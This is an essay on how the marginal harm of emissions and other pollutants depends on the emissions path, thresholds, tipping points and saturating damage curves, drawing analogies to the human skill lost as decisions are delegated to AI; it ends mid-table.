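Legal Planet's *A Case of Reverse Causation?* concludes from this that charging for emissions at their social cost will change the path of emissions, and with it the social cost. The right charge is therefore the social cost calculated with the charge in place, which may be lower than the social cost calculated without it.

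In the model in *The social cost of carbon emissions* (Foley, Rezai and Taylor, 2013), a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $55 of harm if the world cuts emissions as far as is worthwhile, and about $410 if it carries on as usual.

Part of the gap comes from the discount rate, which also depends on the path. Economists commonly calculate it as

r = ρ + ηg

where ρ measures impatience, g is the growth of consumption and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Foley and colleagues set ρ at 1% and η at 2. If consumption grows by 0.5% a year, the discount rate is 2%, but if climate damage makes consumption shrink by 0.5% a year, the rate is zero. On their business-as-usual path, damage eventually takes about 30% of potential output and people become poorer than they are today. Future losses then count for more, both because they are larger and because they fall on poorer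 people.

Foley and colleagues warn that treating the social cost of carbon as independent of the emissions path is a methodological error. They criticise the US government's 2010 estimates for using fixed discount rates and for averaging results from different models. Their own figures are $55 for a world that cuts emissions and $410 for one that doesn't. The average, about $232, is more than four times the first figure and little more than half the second, so an estimate should state the path it assumes.

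Marten (2014), in *The Role of Scenario Uncertainty in Estimating the Benefits of Carbon Mitigation*, tested which part of the forecast matters most, using sets of 400 possible futures in which population, income and emissions varied together. Including this uncertainty raised the expected cost of a tonne, mostly through income. If growth is slower than expected, future people will be poorer and the discount rate lower. Marten found that uncertainty about the baseline might matter more than uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The possibility that other countries would adopt climate policies while the United States did not made almost no difference, because the experts Marten relied on thought it unlikely. Emission forecasts would probably have mattered more with a damage curve as steep as Weitzman's.

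### Harm that lasts and harm that passes

For harm that passes, like a traffic delay, the cost of one more unit depends on the quantity at the time. For harm that lasts, the slope of the damage curve matters in every year that the effect remains:

cost of one more unit = Σ (slope in year t) × (share of the effect left in year t) × (discount factor for year t)

Carbon dioxide is close to an extreme case because its warming hardly fades, whereas road congestion clears within hours. Dietz and Venmans report that a tonne's warming reaches its full size within five to ten years and then stays roughly constant. The ocean absorbs carbon from the air over time, but it also takes up less heat as it warms, and the two effects offset each other. If people stopped emitting carbon dioxide, the temperature would stay about where it was.

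A tonne emitted in 1960 and a tonne emitted in 2010 warm the planet about equally today, just as two cars on the same road delay the others equally whichever arrived first. But the tonne from 1960 has already done decades of damage, which removing it now would not undo. Agarwala and Tol estimate the damage that emissions had done by 2015, adding interest for the years since the losses occurred. The total is about $25 per tonne of carbon for emissions from 1960 and close to zero for those from 2015, which had less than a year to do harm.

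Past emissions can cause much more damage in the future than they have so far. Nature Asia (2026) reports a study by Burke and colleagues, which finds that taking one long-haul flight a year over the past decade leads to about $25,000 of future damage by 2100. The study also suggests that removing carbon from the air works well only if it is done at the time of emission, because damage builds up during any delay.

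The harm from a delegated decision can be brief or lasting. If an AI system wrongly refuses a loan and a bank employee corrects the mistake a week later, how many decisions other people delegate in 2040 matters little, because the harm is over by then. If a ministry closes the office that used to hear appeals, the effect may last for decades. The harm would depend partly on whether other ministries later close theirs too, since citizens who lose one route of appeal can often still use another. Estimating that harm today would therefore require forecasting how much others will delegate.

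### How well researchers know the damage curve

The world has warmed by little more than 1°C, and at that level the rival damage functions give almost the same result. Nordhaus's formula gives a loss of 0.24% of output at 1°C and Weitzman's gives 0.25%, but at 6°C they give 8% and 50%. Because no measurement of damage so far could show which is right, Russell and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet know the correct function. They quote the economist Robert Pindyck's complaint that the damage functions in most climate-economy models "are completely made up".

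According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), the convexity of the damage function is among the most important determinants of the optimal carbon tax. Yet much recent work has changed the height of the curve more than its shape. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) explains how the 2023 version of DICE arrives at a loss of 3.12% of output at 3°C. Published studies account for 1.62 points, and the modellers add 1 point for climate tipping points and 0.5 for omitted harms and remaining uncertainty, so nearly half of the total is an adjustment. If the curve is still quadratic, raising the loss at 3°C from 2.1% to 3.12% increases the cost per tonne by about half but leaves the ratio of marginal to average damage per degree at 2.

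*Meta-emulation* (2025) analyses how published estimates vary with their assumptions. Increasing the assumed damage at 2.5°C by 1% of GDP raises the median cost by $20 per tonne of carbon, while raising the rate of impatience by one percentage point lowers it by $66.

Other studies have moved the figure much further:

| Source of the estimate | Cost per tonne of carbon dioxide | What is different about it |
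|---|---|---|
| Agarwala and Tol | About $2 | Richer countries become less vulnerable |
| Scripps Institution of Oceanography | $97 | Includes damage to the ocean |
| Bilal and Känzig | $1,056 | Uses global instead of local temperature |

Agarwala and Tol fitted nine alternative functions to published estimates of total damage and weighted each by how well it fitted. Their figure is low mainly because they assume growing incomes protect people. The Scripps researchers added $46 a tonne for harm that earlier estimates had left out (Jacobo, 2026, *Damage to the ocean nearly doubles economic cost of climate change*). Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig's approach made the largest difference. Harvard Gazette (2024) compares their estimate of $1,056 a tonne with a recent estimate of $185 based on local temperatures.

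One of the most influential recent studies of climate damage has been retracted. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research projected in *Nature* that climate change would reduce world income by 19% within 26 years. According to Retraction Watch (2025), critics found anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan. With Uzbekistan included, the paper's method projected a 62% loss of world output by 2100, about three times as large as similar earlier estimates. Removing the country brought the result close to those estimates.

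Christof Schötz, another researcher at the institute, argued that the paper had also understated its uncertainty. Regions in the same economic zone tend to have good and bad years together, so they provide less independent evidence than the paper assumed. The authors revised their projection to 17%, with a wider range. *Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction, and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) announced the retraction on 3 December 2025. The authors plan to submit a new version, but Schötz says it still ignores many of the correlations.

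The retraction also affected financial regulators. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* notes that a network of central banks and supervisors had recently used the retracted paper to update its climate scenarios.

The small change from 19% to 17% is somewhat reassuring about the next few decades. The end-of-century projection is more worrying, because faulty data from one country roughly tripled it. Estimates of how nonlinear the damage is depend heavily on such distant projections, so they are likely to be less robust than estimates of near-term damage.

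### Where official US use stands

American agencies used the social cost of carbon for years to put a dollar value on the climate effects of new rules. Kemp and Van Doren (2025), in *How Should We Value the Future?*, trace the official figure from $42 per ton of carbon dioxide under President Obama to $7 or less in President Trump's first term and $190 under President Biden. They attribute much of the change to discount rates. The Biden figure used a 2% rate, and at the earlier 3% the new model's result was much closer to the old one. The changes in the official figure are therefore weak evidence about whether researchers had revised their view of the damage curve.

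Counting only domestic harm also lowers the figure. In Bilal and Känzig's results, $211 of the $1,056 is harm to the United States, so people elsewhere bear four fifths of the harm from a tonne emitted in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, supporters of the global figure argue that American cuts may encourage other countries to make their own, which would benefit Americans. Opponents doubt that other countries would fully reciprocate.

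The federal government has largely abandoned the figure. After an executive order by President Trump, the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) ended the policy of keeping a uniform estimate. It tells agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as the law plainly requires, and predicts that "few to none" of their decisions will need a dollar value. It says that even an agency that has to count its emissions should not price them, because the uncertainties are too great and the numbers would mislead the public.

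The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) soon followed this approach in its proposal to repeal carbon limits for power plants, which put no value on the resulting climate damage (Chemnick, 2025, *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*). In February 2026 the administration went further and revoked the endangerment finding, the 2009 ruling that greenhouse gases threaten human health. Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026) explain in *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* that the finding had triggered the legal duty to regulate these gases, and they expected court challenges to the repeal. By October the EPA had also issued its final rule on power plants, a partial repeal (GAO, *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*).

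The wide range of estimates supports the budget office's point about uncertainty. But when an agency leaves climate damage out of a rule's dollar costs and benefits, the total is the same as if one more tonne did no harm. None of the four damage functions that Russell and colleagues tested gives a figure near zero on any of the emission paths.

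## Harm with a threshold or a ceiling

Traffic delay and most of the climate damage curves rise smoothly, so the next unit does about as much harm as the one before it. This is not true at a threshold, where total harm jumps or a system moves to a different lasting state. Near a ceiling, where total harm has levelled off, successive units still do similar amounts of harm, but people can easily misread a small amount. The next unit may do little harm only because earlier units have already destroyed most of what could be destroyed.

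### One lorry too many

Suppose a bridge can carry ten lorries and collapses under eleven. The first ten lorries do no harm, and the eleventh destroys the bridge. The average harm is one eleventh of a bridge per lorry, but no lorry has that marginal harm.

As with cars on a road, the last lorry to arrive is no more responsible than the others. If a bridge can hold ten lorries and eleven drive onto it, each has a marginal harm equal to the loss of the whole bridge, because the bridge would have stood if any one of them had stayed off. If twelve drive onto it, no single driver could have prevented the collapse, so each has a marginal harm of zero even though together they destroyed the bridge. When everyone knows where the threshold is, marginal harm is a poor guide, and the sensible rule is to allow no more than ten lorries on the bridge.

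### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Suppose a society would suffer a large loss, L, if the share of its decisions delegated to AI passed a critical level, and people think that level is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 80%. These numbers are invented. Some models of human skill contain a threshold, but nobody has shown that a whole society has one.

The expected marginal harm of one more percentage point is the chance that it crosses the threshold, multiplied by L. At the start, each of the 40 points in the range has a 1 in 40 chance of being the critical one, so each adds an expected harm of L/40. If the society reaches 60% safely, the threshold must lie in the remaining 20 points, and the expected harm of the next point rises to L/20. In general, once the society has safely reached a share of s percent, the expected harm of the next point is L/(80 − s).

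| AI share safely reached | Cost of the next point | Chance, at the start, of getting this far safely | Cost × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | L/40 | 1 | L/40 |
| 60% | L/20 | 1/2 | L/40 |
| 70% | L/10 | 1/4 | L/40 |
| 79% | L | 1/40 | L/40 |

Both ways of counting are correct. Expected total harm, calculated before anyone starts, rises in a straight line across the range. The expected harm from the next point rises along the way only because each safe step rules out part of the range, which makes the threshold more likely to be just ahead. The last column is constant because a step that looks twice as dangerous when the society reaches it was half as likely to be reached.

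Lemoine and Traeger (2012) apply the same formula to warming in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*. In their main case, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between the highest temperature so far and 4.27°C above the 1900 level. By that formula, if the world has reached 1.5°C without crossing the threshold, the next tenth of a degree has a 3.6% chance of crossing it. At 3°C, the chance is 7.9%.

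After safe experience, going one step beyond the explored range adds expected harm, but going one step back avoids none. In the example, the point from 59% to 60% turned out to be harmless, so undoing it would avoid no risk, while the point from 60% to 61% adds L/20 in expected harm. Lemoine and Traeger show that this gap can make it best to stay at the edge of the explored range for a long time. In a version of their model where temperature responds to emissions at once, the best policy holds temperature constant for most of a century. When they include the real delay in warming, the plateau disappears, because nobody can control the temperature that precisely.

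The steep rise in the table depends on being certain that a threshold exists. If people think there is a 50% chance that there is none, the expected harm from the next point is L/80 at the start, L/60 after a safe climb to 60%, and L/50 after 70%. This rise is much slower because each safe step is also evidence that no threshold exists. Safe experience can even reduce the expected harm from the next step. If people were 90% sure that the threshold lay between 40% and 50%, and spread the rest of their belief evenly up to 80%, the expected harm from the next point would be about L/11 at the start and only L/30 once they had safely passed 50%.

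The baseline matters here too. If the AI share will reach 80% whatever anyone does, one more point today can only make it cross the threshold sooner.

### If nobody notices the crossing

All these figures assume that people would notice a crossing at once. If the loss instead takes decades to appear and gives no early sign, reaching 60% without trouble is no evidence about where the threshold is, and the next point still adds L/40 to the expected loss. This is less than L/20 because there is already a 50% chance that the society has crossed the threshold, in which case one more point changes nothing. If half of all crossings would have become visible by then, and none had been seen, the next point would add L/30.

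The lower marginal harm is therefore not reassuring here. The expected loss already incurred is L/2 if crossing the threshold is invisible, compared with zero if a crossing would be obvious and has not happened.

In the climate system, harm often comes long after a threshold is crossed. According to the Global Challenges Foundation (2025), warm-water coral reefs have already reached their tipping point and will probably die back over the next two decades. *Tipping Points Research Makes Urgent Case for Limiting Global Temperature Rise* (Global Observatory, 2022) describes a review of more than 200 papers that identified sixteen parts of the climate system that could tip. For five of them, the reviewers could not rule out that the warming at the time was already enough to tip them.

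Economists have only partly worked out how to act under such delays. In Liski and Salanié's *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, reaching an untried level may trigger a catastrophe that arrives after a random delay, so past experiments may already have set one off. The best policy can be to stop experimenting and resume once enough time has passed for the earlier steps to look safe. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, study a threshold that makes a catastrophe more likely without causing it immediately. Survival is then only weak evidence that the threshold is still ahead. Tankov (2025) assumes that people can measure a crossing only with error, and finds that the best climate policy alternates between strong and weak periods as the perceived danger rises and falls.

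### What climate tipping points add to the cost of a tonne

When the threshold's location is uncertain, even an enormous loss can add only a modest amount to the cost of each tonne. As a rough calculation, if the world has safely reached 1.5°C and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from there to 4.27°C, one tonne has about a 1 in 6 trillion chance of crossing it, using Dietz and Venmans's estimate of 0.00048°C of warming per billion tonnes. A loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year's world output, would therefore add about $17 to the cost of that tonne, before discounting.

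Lemoine and Traeger did the full calculation with a version of Nordhaus's DICE model. They considered two tipping points, one that makes the climate more sensitive to carbon dioxide and one that makes oceans and plants absorb less of it. The best carbon tax in 2015, which equals the social cost of carbon on the best path, was about $10 per tonne without a tipping point and $13.50 to $14 with the strongest version of either. The result depends on where people think the threshold might be. If they put its upper limit at 3°C instead of 4.27°C, the tax rises to as much as $16.50. As the limit goes up, the effect fades.

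Most of the increase comes from the chance that extra emissions will trigger the crossing, now or later. Lemoine and Traeger separate this from a second effect, which is that a tonne already in the air may do more damage after a crossing than before it. The immediate part of the second effect was negligible. Their *Tipping the Climate Dominoes* (2014) added a third tipping point, which makes economic damage rise with the cube of warming instead of the square. The three tipping points together roughly doubled the 2015 tax, from $5.70 to $11.

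*Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Dietz, Rising and colleagues, 2021) combined models of eight tipping points from earlier studies and ran the combined model 10,000 times. Including the tipping points raised the expected social cost of carbon from $52.03 to $64.80, or 24.5%. More than half of the increase came from methane escaping from the ocean floor and a third from thawing permafrost. Two of the eight lowered the cost, including a slowdown of the Atlantic currents that carry heat north, because it spares some countries harmful warming.

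| Source | Tipping points | Cost per tonne without them | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemoine and Traeger | One, strongest versions | About $10 | $13.50 to $14 |
| Lemoine and Traeger | Three | $5.70 | $11 |
| Dietz and colleagues | Eight | $52.03 | $64.80 |

*Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (2016) gives a much higher estimate, with the cost rising from $15 to $116. Part of that increase reflects a different assumption about how much policymakers dislike risk. The increase that Dietz and colleagues found also depended on attitudes to risk. It went from 24.5% to 58.2% when they assumed that an extra dollar loses value faster as people get richer, which also implies a stronger dislike of risk. A few very bad runs caused most of that change. Across all the uncertainties they considered, the average increase was 42.8%, and the cost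 at least doubled in about a tenth of runs.

Critics think even these figures are far too low. Dietz and colleagues estimated that tipping points would reduce world consumption by only about 1.4% at 6°C of warming. Keen, Lenton and colleagues, in *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled*, call such a small loss inconceivable at a temperature the Earth last reached about 40 million years ago. They also reject the idea that losing the Atlantic currents could benefit the world economy, since other research predicts a severe fall in food production.

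In their *Reply to Keen et al* (2022), Dietz and colleagues point out that the 1.4% is only the extra damage from tipping points, and that the total damage from 6°C of warming is much larger. This answers part of the complaint, but they agree that their numbers are probably too low, because the models omit some tipping points, some links between them and many kinds of harm. For example, their main model counts only the carbon released by the death of the Amazon rainforest, which adds just 0.1% to the cost of a tonne.

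More recently, Schaumann and Alastrué de Asenjo (2025), in *Weakening AMOC reduces ocean carbon uptake*, found that weaker Atlantic currents would also leave more carbon in the air, which could by itself turn the supposed benefit into a net cost. Hansen, Alastrué de Asenjo and colleagues (2026) used newer climate simulations and considered only temperature. They still found that the weakening lowers the cost of a tonne. The two results are compatible because they cover different effects.

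An increase of a quarter is probably a lower bound. In *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,823 estimates from 147 studies and found that including tipping points in damages raises the social cost of carbon by around 50%. Only about 2% of the estimates included tipping points in the climate itself. The researchers they surveyed thought the literature gave tipping points too little weight.

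### A lake that stayed murky

Crossing a threshold may also make the harm hard to reverse. Lake Veluwe, a shallow lake in the Netherlands, had clear water and beds of underwater plants until the late 1960s. Phosphorus from sewage and farms fed algae, which blocked the light. Once phosphorus passed roughly 0.2 milligrams per litre, the plant beds collapsed and the lake turned murky.

The authorities cut the phosphorus sharply from 1979, but the lake did not clear when the concentration fell below the level at which it had turned murky. Without plants to hold down the mud, wind and bottom-feeding fish kept stirring it up, and the murky water stopped new plants from growing. The plants spread again only in the 1990s, when phosphorus had fallen to about 0.1 milligrams per litre and fishermen had removed many of the bream.

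Between those two concentrations, a lake can be clear or murky at the same phosphorus level, depending on its history, so no single curve D(x) can describe it. As phosphorus rises in a clear lake, marginal harm is small until the plants collapse. After that, cutting phosphorus from 0.2 to 0.15 achieves little, and a regulator who judged the policy on that first result would give up too early.

Delegation could have the same property, though this is only an inference from the lake. If institutions dismiss the people who used to make a decision and stop training new ones, lowering the share of decisions made by AI to its level when those people were still employed would not bring them back.

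### Harm that runs out of things to damage

Keen and colleagues propose an S-shaped damage curve, which rises slowly, steepens and then levels off. Their curve, for harms that don't pass through markets, gives a loss of 50% at 2°C and 99% at 4°C. An extra tenth of a degree adds 6 percentage points to the loss at 2°C and less than 0.2 at 4°C. The curve also gives a loss of 8% at 1°C, which the world has already passed, so it looks too steep at the start. The Burke climate damage function flattens for a similar reason, as warming leaves less income to lose.

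In 1972, William Baumol and David Bradford identified a problem that such ceilings cause for the standard theory of pollution. If one activity harms another strongly enough, a compromise between them can be worse than either extreme. For example, a laundry might earn $100 a day in clean air and lose $10 for each unit of smoke from a power station. It closes at ten units, so further smoke costs it nothing. The power station earns $8 per unit of smoke and can produce up to 12 units.

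| Units of smoke | Power station earns | Laundry earns | Total | Harm from one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $100 | $100 | $10 |
| 5 | $40 | $50 | $90 | $10 |
| 10 | $80 | $0 | $80 | $0 |
| 12 | $96 | $0 | $96 | $0 |

The best outcome is no smoke. But suppose the station is already producing 12 units when a regulator starts charging it for its marginal harm. The charge is zero, so the station keeps running. If the regulator had started from clean air, the charge would have been $10 and the station would never have opened. The same rule supports either outcome, depending on the starting point, so the regulator has to compare the totals to see that no smoke is better.

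David Starrett found a related problem with letting the victim sell permission to pollute. At a price of $1 per unit, the laundry could sell 1,000 permits, collect $1,000 and close, losing only $100. At any price above zero it would want to sell without limit, and at a price of zero it would sell nothing while the station still wanted 12 permits, so no price makes supply equal demand. The problem is very general because it arises from the laundry's ability to cap its losses by shutting down.

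### Fine particles in clean and dirty air

Fine particles, which come from engines, power stations and fires, are the best-studied case of harm that may rise most steeply at low concentrations. Epidemiologists follow large groups of people for years and compare death rates between places with different concentrations of particles in the air, measured in micrograms per cubic metre.

Qian Di and colleagues (2017) studied about 60 million older Americans. Each additional 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter of air was associated with a 7.3% higher death rate overall, but a 13.6% higher rate among people and years with levels below 12 micrograms. In a town with 1,000 deaths a year, each additional microgram would correspond to about 7 more deaths across the whole range and about 13 more in the cleaner air. Maciej Strak and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in eight European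 studies with 325,000 participants. An additional 5 micrograms was associated with 13% more deaths overall and 30% more where levels were below 12 micrograms.

These comparisons are observational, and people in places with clean and dirty air differ in many ways, as do the particles they breathe. The American and European data also come mostly from places with fairly clean air, so they provide little direct evidence about the dirtiest cities.

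For years, researchers filled that gap with studies of smokers, who inhale far more particles than anyone breathes from city air. The resulting curve was steep at first and then very flat, much like the one for cigarettes and heart disease. But Peng Yin and colleagues (2017) followed about 190,000 Chinese men, who breathed 44 micrograms on average, and found 9% more deaths for each extra 10 micrograms. That is slightly more than the overall American figure, and a very flat curve would have predicted much less.

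Richard Burnett and colleagues (2018) then fitted a new curve using only studies of outdoor air, including the Chinese one. They estimated that fine particles caused 8.9 million deaths worldwide in 2015, compared with 4.0 million from the older curve. Scott Weichenthal and colleagues (2022) used Canadian data to argue that risk rises especially fast at the lowest concentrations. The evidence supports the view that each added microgram causes more deaths in very clean air than in moderately polluted air, but how much further the curve flattens in the dirtiest cities is still unsettled.

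The shape of the curve affects how governments might spend money on cleaner air. If it is concave, cutting pollution by one microgram per cubic meter saves more lives per million people in a clean city than in a very polluted one. The polluted city has far more deaths to prevent, but it would need a large reduction to get most of the benefit.

The marginal harm of nitrogen oxides can be negative, counting only their effect on ozone, the main irritant in summer smog. *The policy implications of non-convex environmental damages* (Repetto, 1987) used smog control as a case study of the problem that Baumol, Bradford and Starrett had raised in theory. Ozone forms when sunlight acts on nitrogen oxides and organic vapours. Where nitrogen oxides are scarce, adding more produces more ozone. Where they are plentiful, as in many city centres, adding more removes ozone and slows the reactions that make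 it. Los Angeles for years had more ozone at weekends, when fewer diesel lorries were running. In such places, a small cut in nitrogen oxides could make the smog worse even though a deep cut could clear it.

### Reading a low marginal harm

An S-shaped curve makes the consequences easy to calculate. Suppose total harm, as a percentage of the worst possible, is

D(x) = 100x²/(x² + 100)

| Quantity | Total harm | Average harm | Marginal harm | Marginal ÷ average |
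|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 80 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 90 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

One more unit adds 0.6 points of harm both at a quantity of 0.3, when almost no harm has been done, and at 30, when nine tenths of the possible harm has been done. Someone who measured only marginal harm could not tell these cases apart. The ratio of marginal to average harm differs between them, but calculating it requires an estimate of total harm.

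The same ambiguity could affect studies of AI. If researchers found that automating one more decision in a ministry barely reduced citizens' influence, the ministry might still be firmly under human control, or citizens might have had little influence left to lose. This is an inference from the curve, and nobody has measured whether delegated decisions follow a similar one. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to find out what citizens could still change if they tried.

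Small reversals can also look worthless when a large one would be worthwhile. Suppose that removing each unit gives up 2 points of benefit. Starting from 30 units, removing one prevents 0.6 points of harm, so it isn't worth doing. Removing ten is worse, because it prevents 10 points of harm but gives up 20 points of benefit. Removing twenty prevents 40 points of harm and gives up 40 points of benefit, so there is no net gain. But removing 29 prevents 89 points of harm and gives up 58 points of benefit, a net gain of 31. A government that tried a small pilot scheme and extended it only if it succeeded would never reach that gain.

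By the same reasoning, a trial that returned 1% of automated decisions to human officials could fail even if returning most of them would work. The officials might need colleagues, training and a working appeals system before their decisions made any difference. But the trial could also fail because returning decisions to officials is a bad idea at any scale. Anyone arguing for the large version therefore needs evidence beyond the failed trial that the curve is S-shaped.

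Whether it is better to spread harm out or concentrate it depends on how much there is. Suppose two identical lakes must take 10 units of pollution between them, and each follows the curve above. An even split does 20 points of harm to each lake, or 40 in total, while putting it all in one lake does 50. With 20 units, an even split does 100 points of harm, and putting it all in one lake does 80. The two policies do equal harm at about 14 units. Above that, it is better to keep one lake nearly clean and put most of the pollution in the other.

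This calculation counts only total harm. The people who live beside the sacrificed lake bear almost all of it, and they are often poorer than those beside the clean one. Once their lake is ruined, the low marginal harm of polluting it also becomes a reason to send more pollution there.

For delegation, the analogous policy would automate some domains almost completely and keep others almost entirely human, instead of automating half of the decisions in every domain. This might preserve more human control in total if each domain had its own S-shaped curve and the domains did not affect one another. The second condition is doubtful because, if Kulveit and colleagues are right about the links between domains, a loss of human control in an automated domain could spread to the ones society had meant to protect.

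## Loss of human skill as more decisions are delegated

People who hand a kind of decision to AI practise it less, and most skills fade without practice. The loss does little harm while the AI works well and nobody has to check it, but it matters when the AI fails or someone has to notice that its answer is wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI weakens the abilities people need to supervise it.

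Two recent mathematical models describe how skill falls as people delegate more, and they can be used to calculate whether the next delegated task reduces skill more than the last. The experimental evidence is much less complete, because most experiments compare people who had AI with people who did not, which gives only two points on the curve of skill against delegation.

### Practice and forgetting

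Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model one person who faces a long series of similar tasks. The person's skill, θ, runs from 0, the level of someone who never practises, to 1, which means perfect work. The person delegates a fraction p of the tasks to AI. Skill then changes at the rate

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

The first term in the square brackets represents learning. People learn only from the tasks they do themselves, a fraction 1 − p, and learn faster when they have more left to learn. The second term represents forgetting, which grows with the fraction delegated, p, and with how much skill they have. Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. The factor θ(1 − θ) in front keeps skill between 0 and 1. Huang and Vishnoi chose it for mathematical reasons and do not present it as a finding about how people learn.

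If the person keeps delegating the same fraction, skill settles where learning and forgetting balance:

long-run skill = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp)

Someone who delegates half the tasks ends up with two thirds of full skill if Δ is 0.5, and one third if Δ is 2.

### The skill cost of one more task

Huang and Vishnoi do not calculate marginal harm, but it follows from their formula. The skill lost is 1 minus the long-run skill:

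D(p) = Δp/(1 − p + Δp)

The slope of this curve is Δ/(1 − p + Δp)² and the average loss is Δ/(1 − p + Δp). Dividing one by the other gives

marginal ÷ average = 1/(1 + (Δ − 1)p)

When Δ is 1, the ratio is always 1, so delegating 30% of the tasks removes 30% of the skill. The harm is convex when forgetting is weaker and concave when it is stronger.

| Fraction delegated | Skill lost, Δ = 0.5 | Marginal ÷ average, Δ = 0.5 | Skill lost, Δ = 2 | Marginal ÷ average, Δ = 2 |
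|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 1.11 | 33% | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.33 | 67% | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 67% | 1.67 | 89% | 0.56 |

When forgetting is weak, a little practice preserves most of the skill, so most of the damage happens as people give up the last of their practice. Going from 80% to full delegation removes a third of the skill. When forgetting is strong, the first few delegated tasks do a lot of damage and leave less skill to lose, so the same step removes only 11%.

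The bend also affects how a team should divide its delegation among members. Suppose a team delegates half its tasks. If every member delegates half, the average loss of skill is 33% when Δ is 0.5 and 67% when Δ is 2. If half the members delegate everything and the others delegate nothing, the average loss is 50% in both cases. It is therefore better for everyone to keep some practice when forgetting is weak, but better for some members to keep doing all their own work when it is strong.

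Nobody has measured Δ for work with AI. Huang and Vishnoi set Δ to 2 in most of their illustrations, but they intend the model to show what kinds of outcomes are possible, not to predict anyone's skill.

The formula also describes only the long run. At any given level of skill, the rate at which skill changes is linear in p. Over a period too short for skill to change much, the loss compared with no delegation is therefore proportional to the fraction delegated, no matter how strong the forgetting is. The results of an hour-long trial could fall on a straight line even if the long-run curve bends sharply.

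### Counting poor performance instead of lost skill

Lost skill is only a stand-in for harm. Huang and Vishnoi measure how badly a person performs alone by squaring the skill gap, (1 − θ)², so someone who lacks 60% of full skill does nine times as badly as someone who lacks 20%. Squaring the total doubles the marginal-to-average ratio. For Δ = 2 it becomes

marginal ÷ average = 2/(1 + p)

which is above 1 for every p below 1. The next delegated task therefore does less than average harm to skill and more than average harm to unaided performance, even though both figures describe the same person.

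On this measure, marginal harm is 8p/(1 + p)³. It rises until the person delegates half of the tasks, then falls slowly but stays above the average harm per delegated task.

Both measures assume that people might have to do any of the tasks without AI, as a pilot might after an autopilot fails. A manager might care only about the mistakes people make on the tasks they still do. That means multiplying the squared gap by 1 − p. With Δ = 2, this harm peaks when people delegate about 56% of the tasks, then falls to zero because they have fewer and fewer tasks left to get wrong. Above 56%, one more delegation reduces it. (A full account would also include the AI's own mistakes.)

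Whether the next delegation does more harm than the average one therefore depends on how fast people forget and on which harm is meant, and neither can be determined from the model.

### When people delegate more because AI does better

So far p has been constant, but people change how much they delegate. In Huang and Vishnoi's full model, they respond to results:

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

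Here θₐ is the AI's skill and κ is how quickly people adjust. Delegation rises while the AI outperforms the person and falls while the person outperforms the AI.

Skill and delegation form a feedback loop. Someone who falls behind the AI delegates more, practises less and falls further behind, while someone who gets ahead of it delegates less and improves. The loop has two lasting outcomes, which are full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. Which one a person reaches depends on which side of a boundary their initial skill and delegation fall.

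For someone exactly as skilled as the AI, the boundary is at

p = (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ)

which is one third when the AI's skill is 0.5 and Δ is 2. A person who starts by delegating 30% of the tasks gets enough practice to pull ahead of the AI and eventually stops delegating. A person who starts at 36% slips behind and ends up delegating everything.

When a person is near the boundary between keeping a skill and losing it, a little extra delegation can determine which happens, whereas far from the boundary it only changes how long the person takes to reach the same outcome. As with any threshold, the marginal harm is concentrated in a narrow band around it, but here each person has a different threshold.

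If everyone in a society delegates slightly more, the long-run loss of skill depends on how many people were already close to their own boundary between keeping the skill and losing it. Total harm could then rise smoothly with the share of decisions delegated to AI, even though each person either keeps the skill or loses it. Whether the curve bends up or down would depend on how many people are near their boundary at each level of delegation, which nobody knows.

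Better AI lowers the share of tasks that anyone can start out delegating without losing the skill. At an AI skill of 0.9, even someone who matches the AI loses the skill if they start by delegating more than about 5% of the tasks. Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a person who starts out less skilled than the AI may do better with it at first, but eventually does worse than they would have without it.

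That last result assumes that practice can bring anyone to perfect skill, while the AI stays short of it. This is doubtful for tasks on which AI already outperforms the best people. If the AI in the model were perfect, everyone who delegated at all would end up with no skill but perfect results, and they would be harmed only if the AI stopped working.

Complete loss of skill is also an extreme case. When Huang and Vishnoi let people in their model learn from studying the AI's work, those who delegate everything keep some skill. If this learning is half as strong as forgetting and the AI's skill is 0.9, they keep a skill level of 0.3. The two outcomes remained in this and the other variations Huang and Vishnoi tried, though many of those results come from simulations rather than proofs.

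### Collapse at a level of AI capability

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) built a similar model with social pressure, so people delegate more when others do. They simulated a group of 100 people at many levels of AI capability, on a scale where 1 matches a human expert.

| AI capability | Average human skill in the long run |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
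| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

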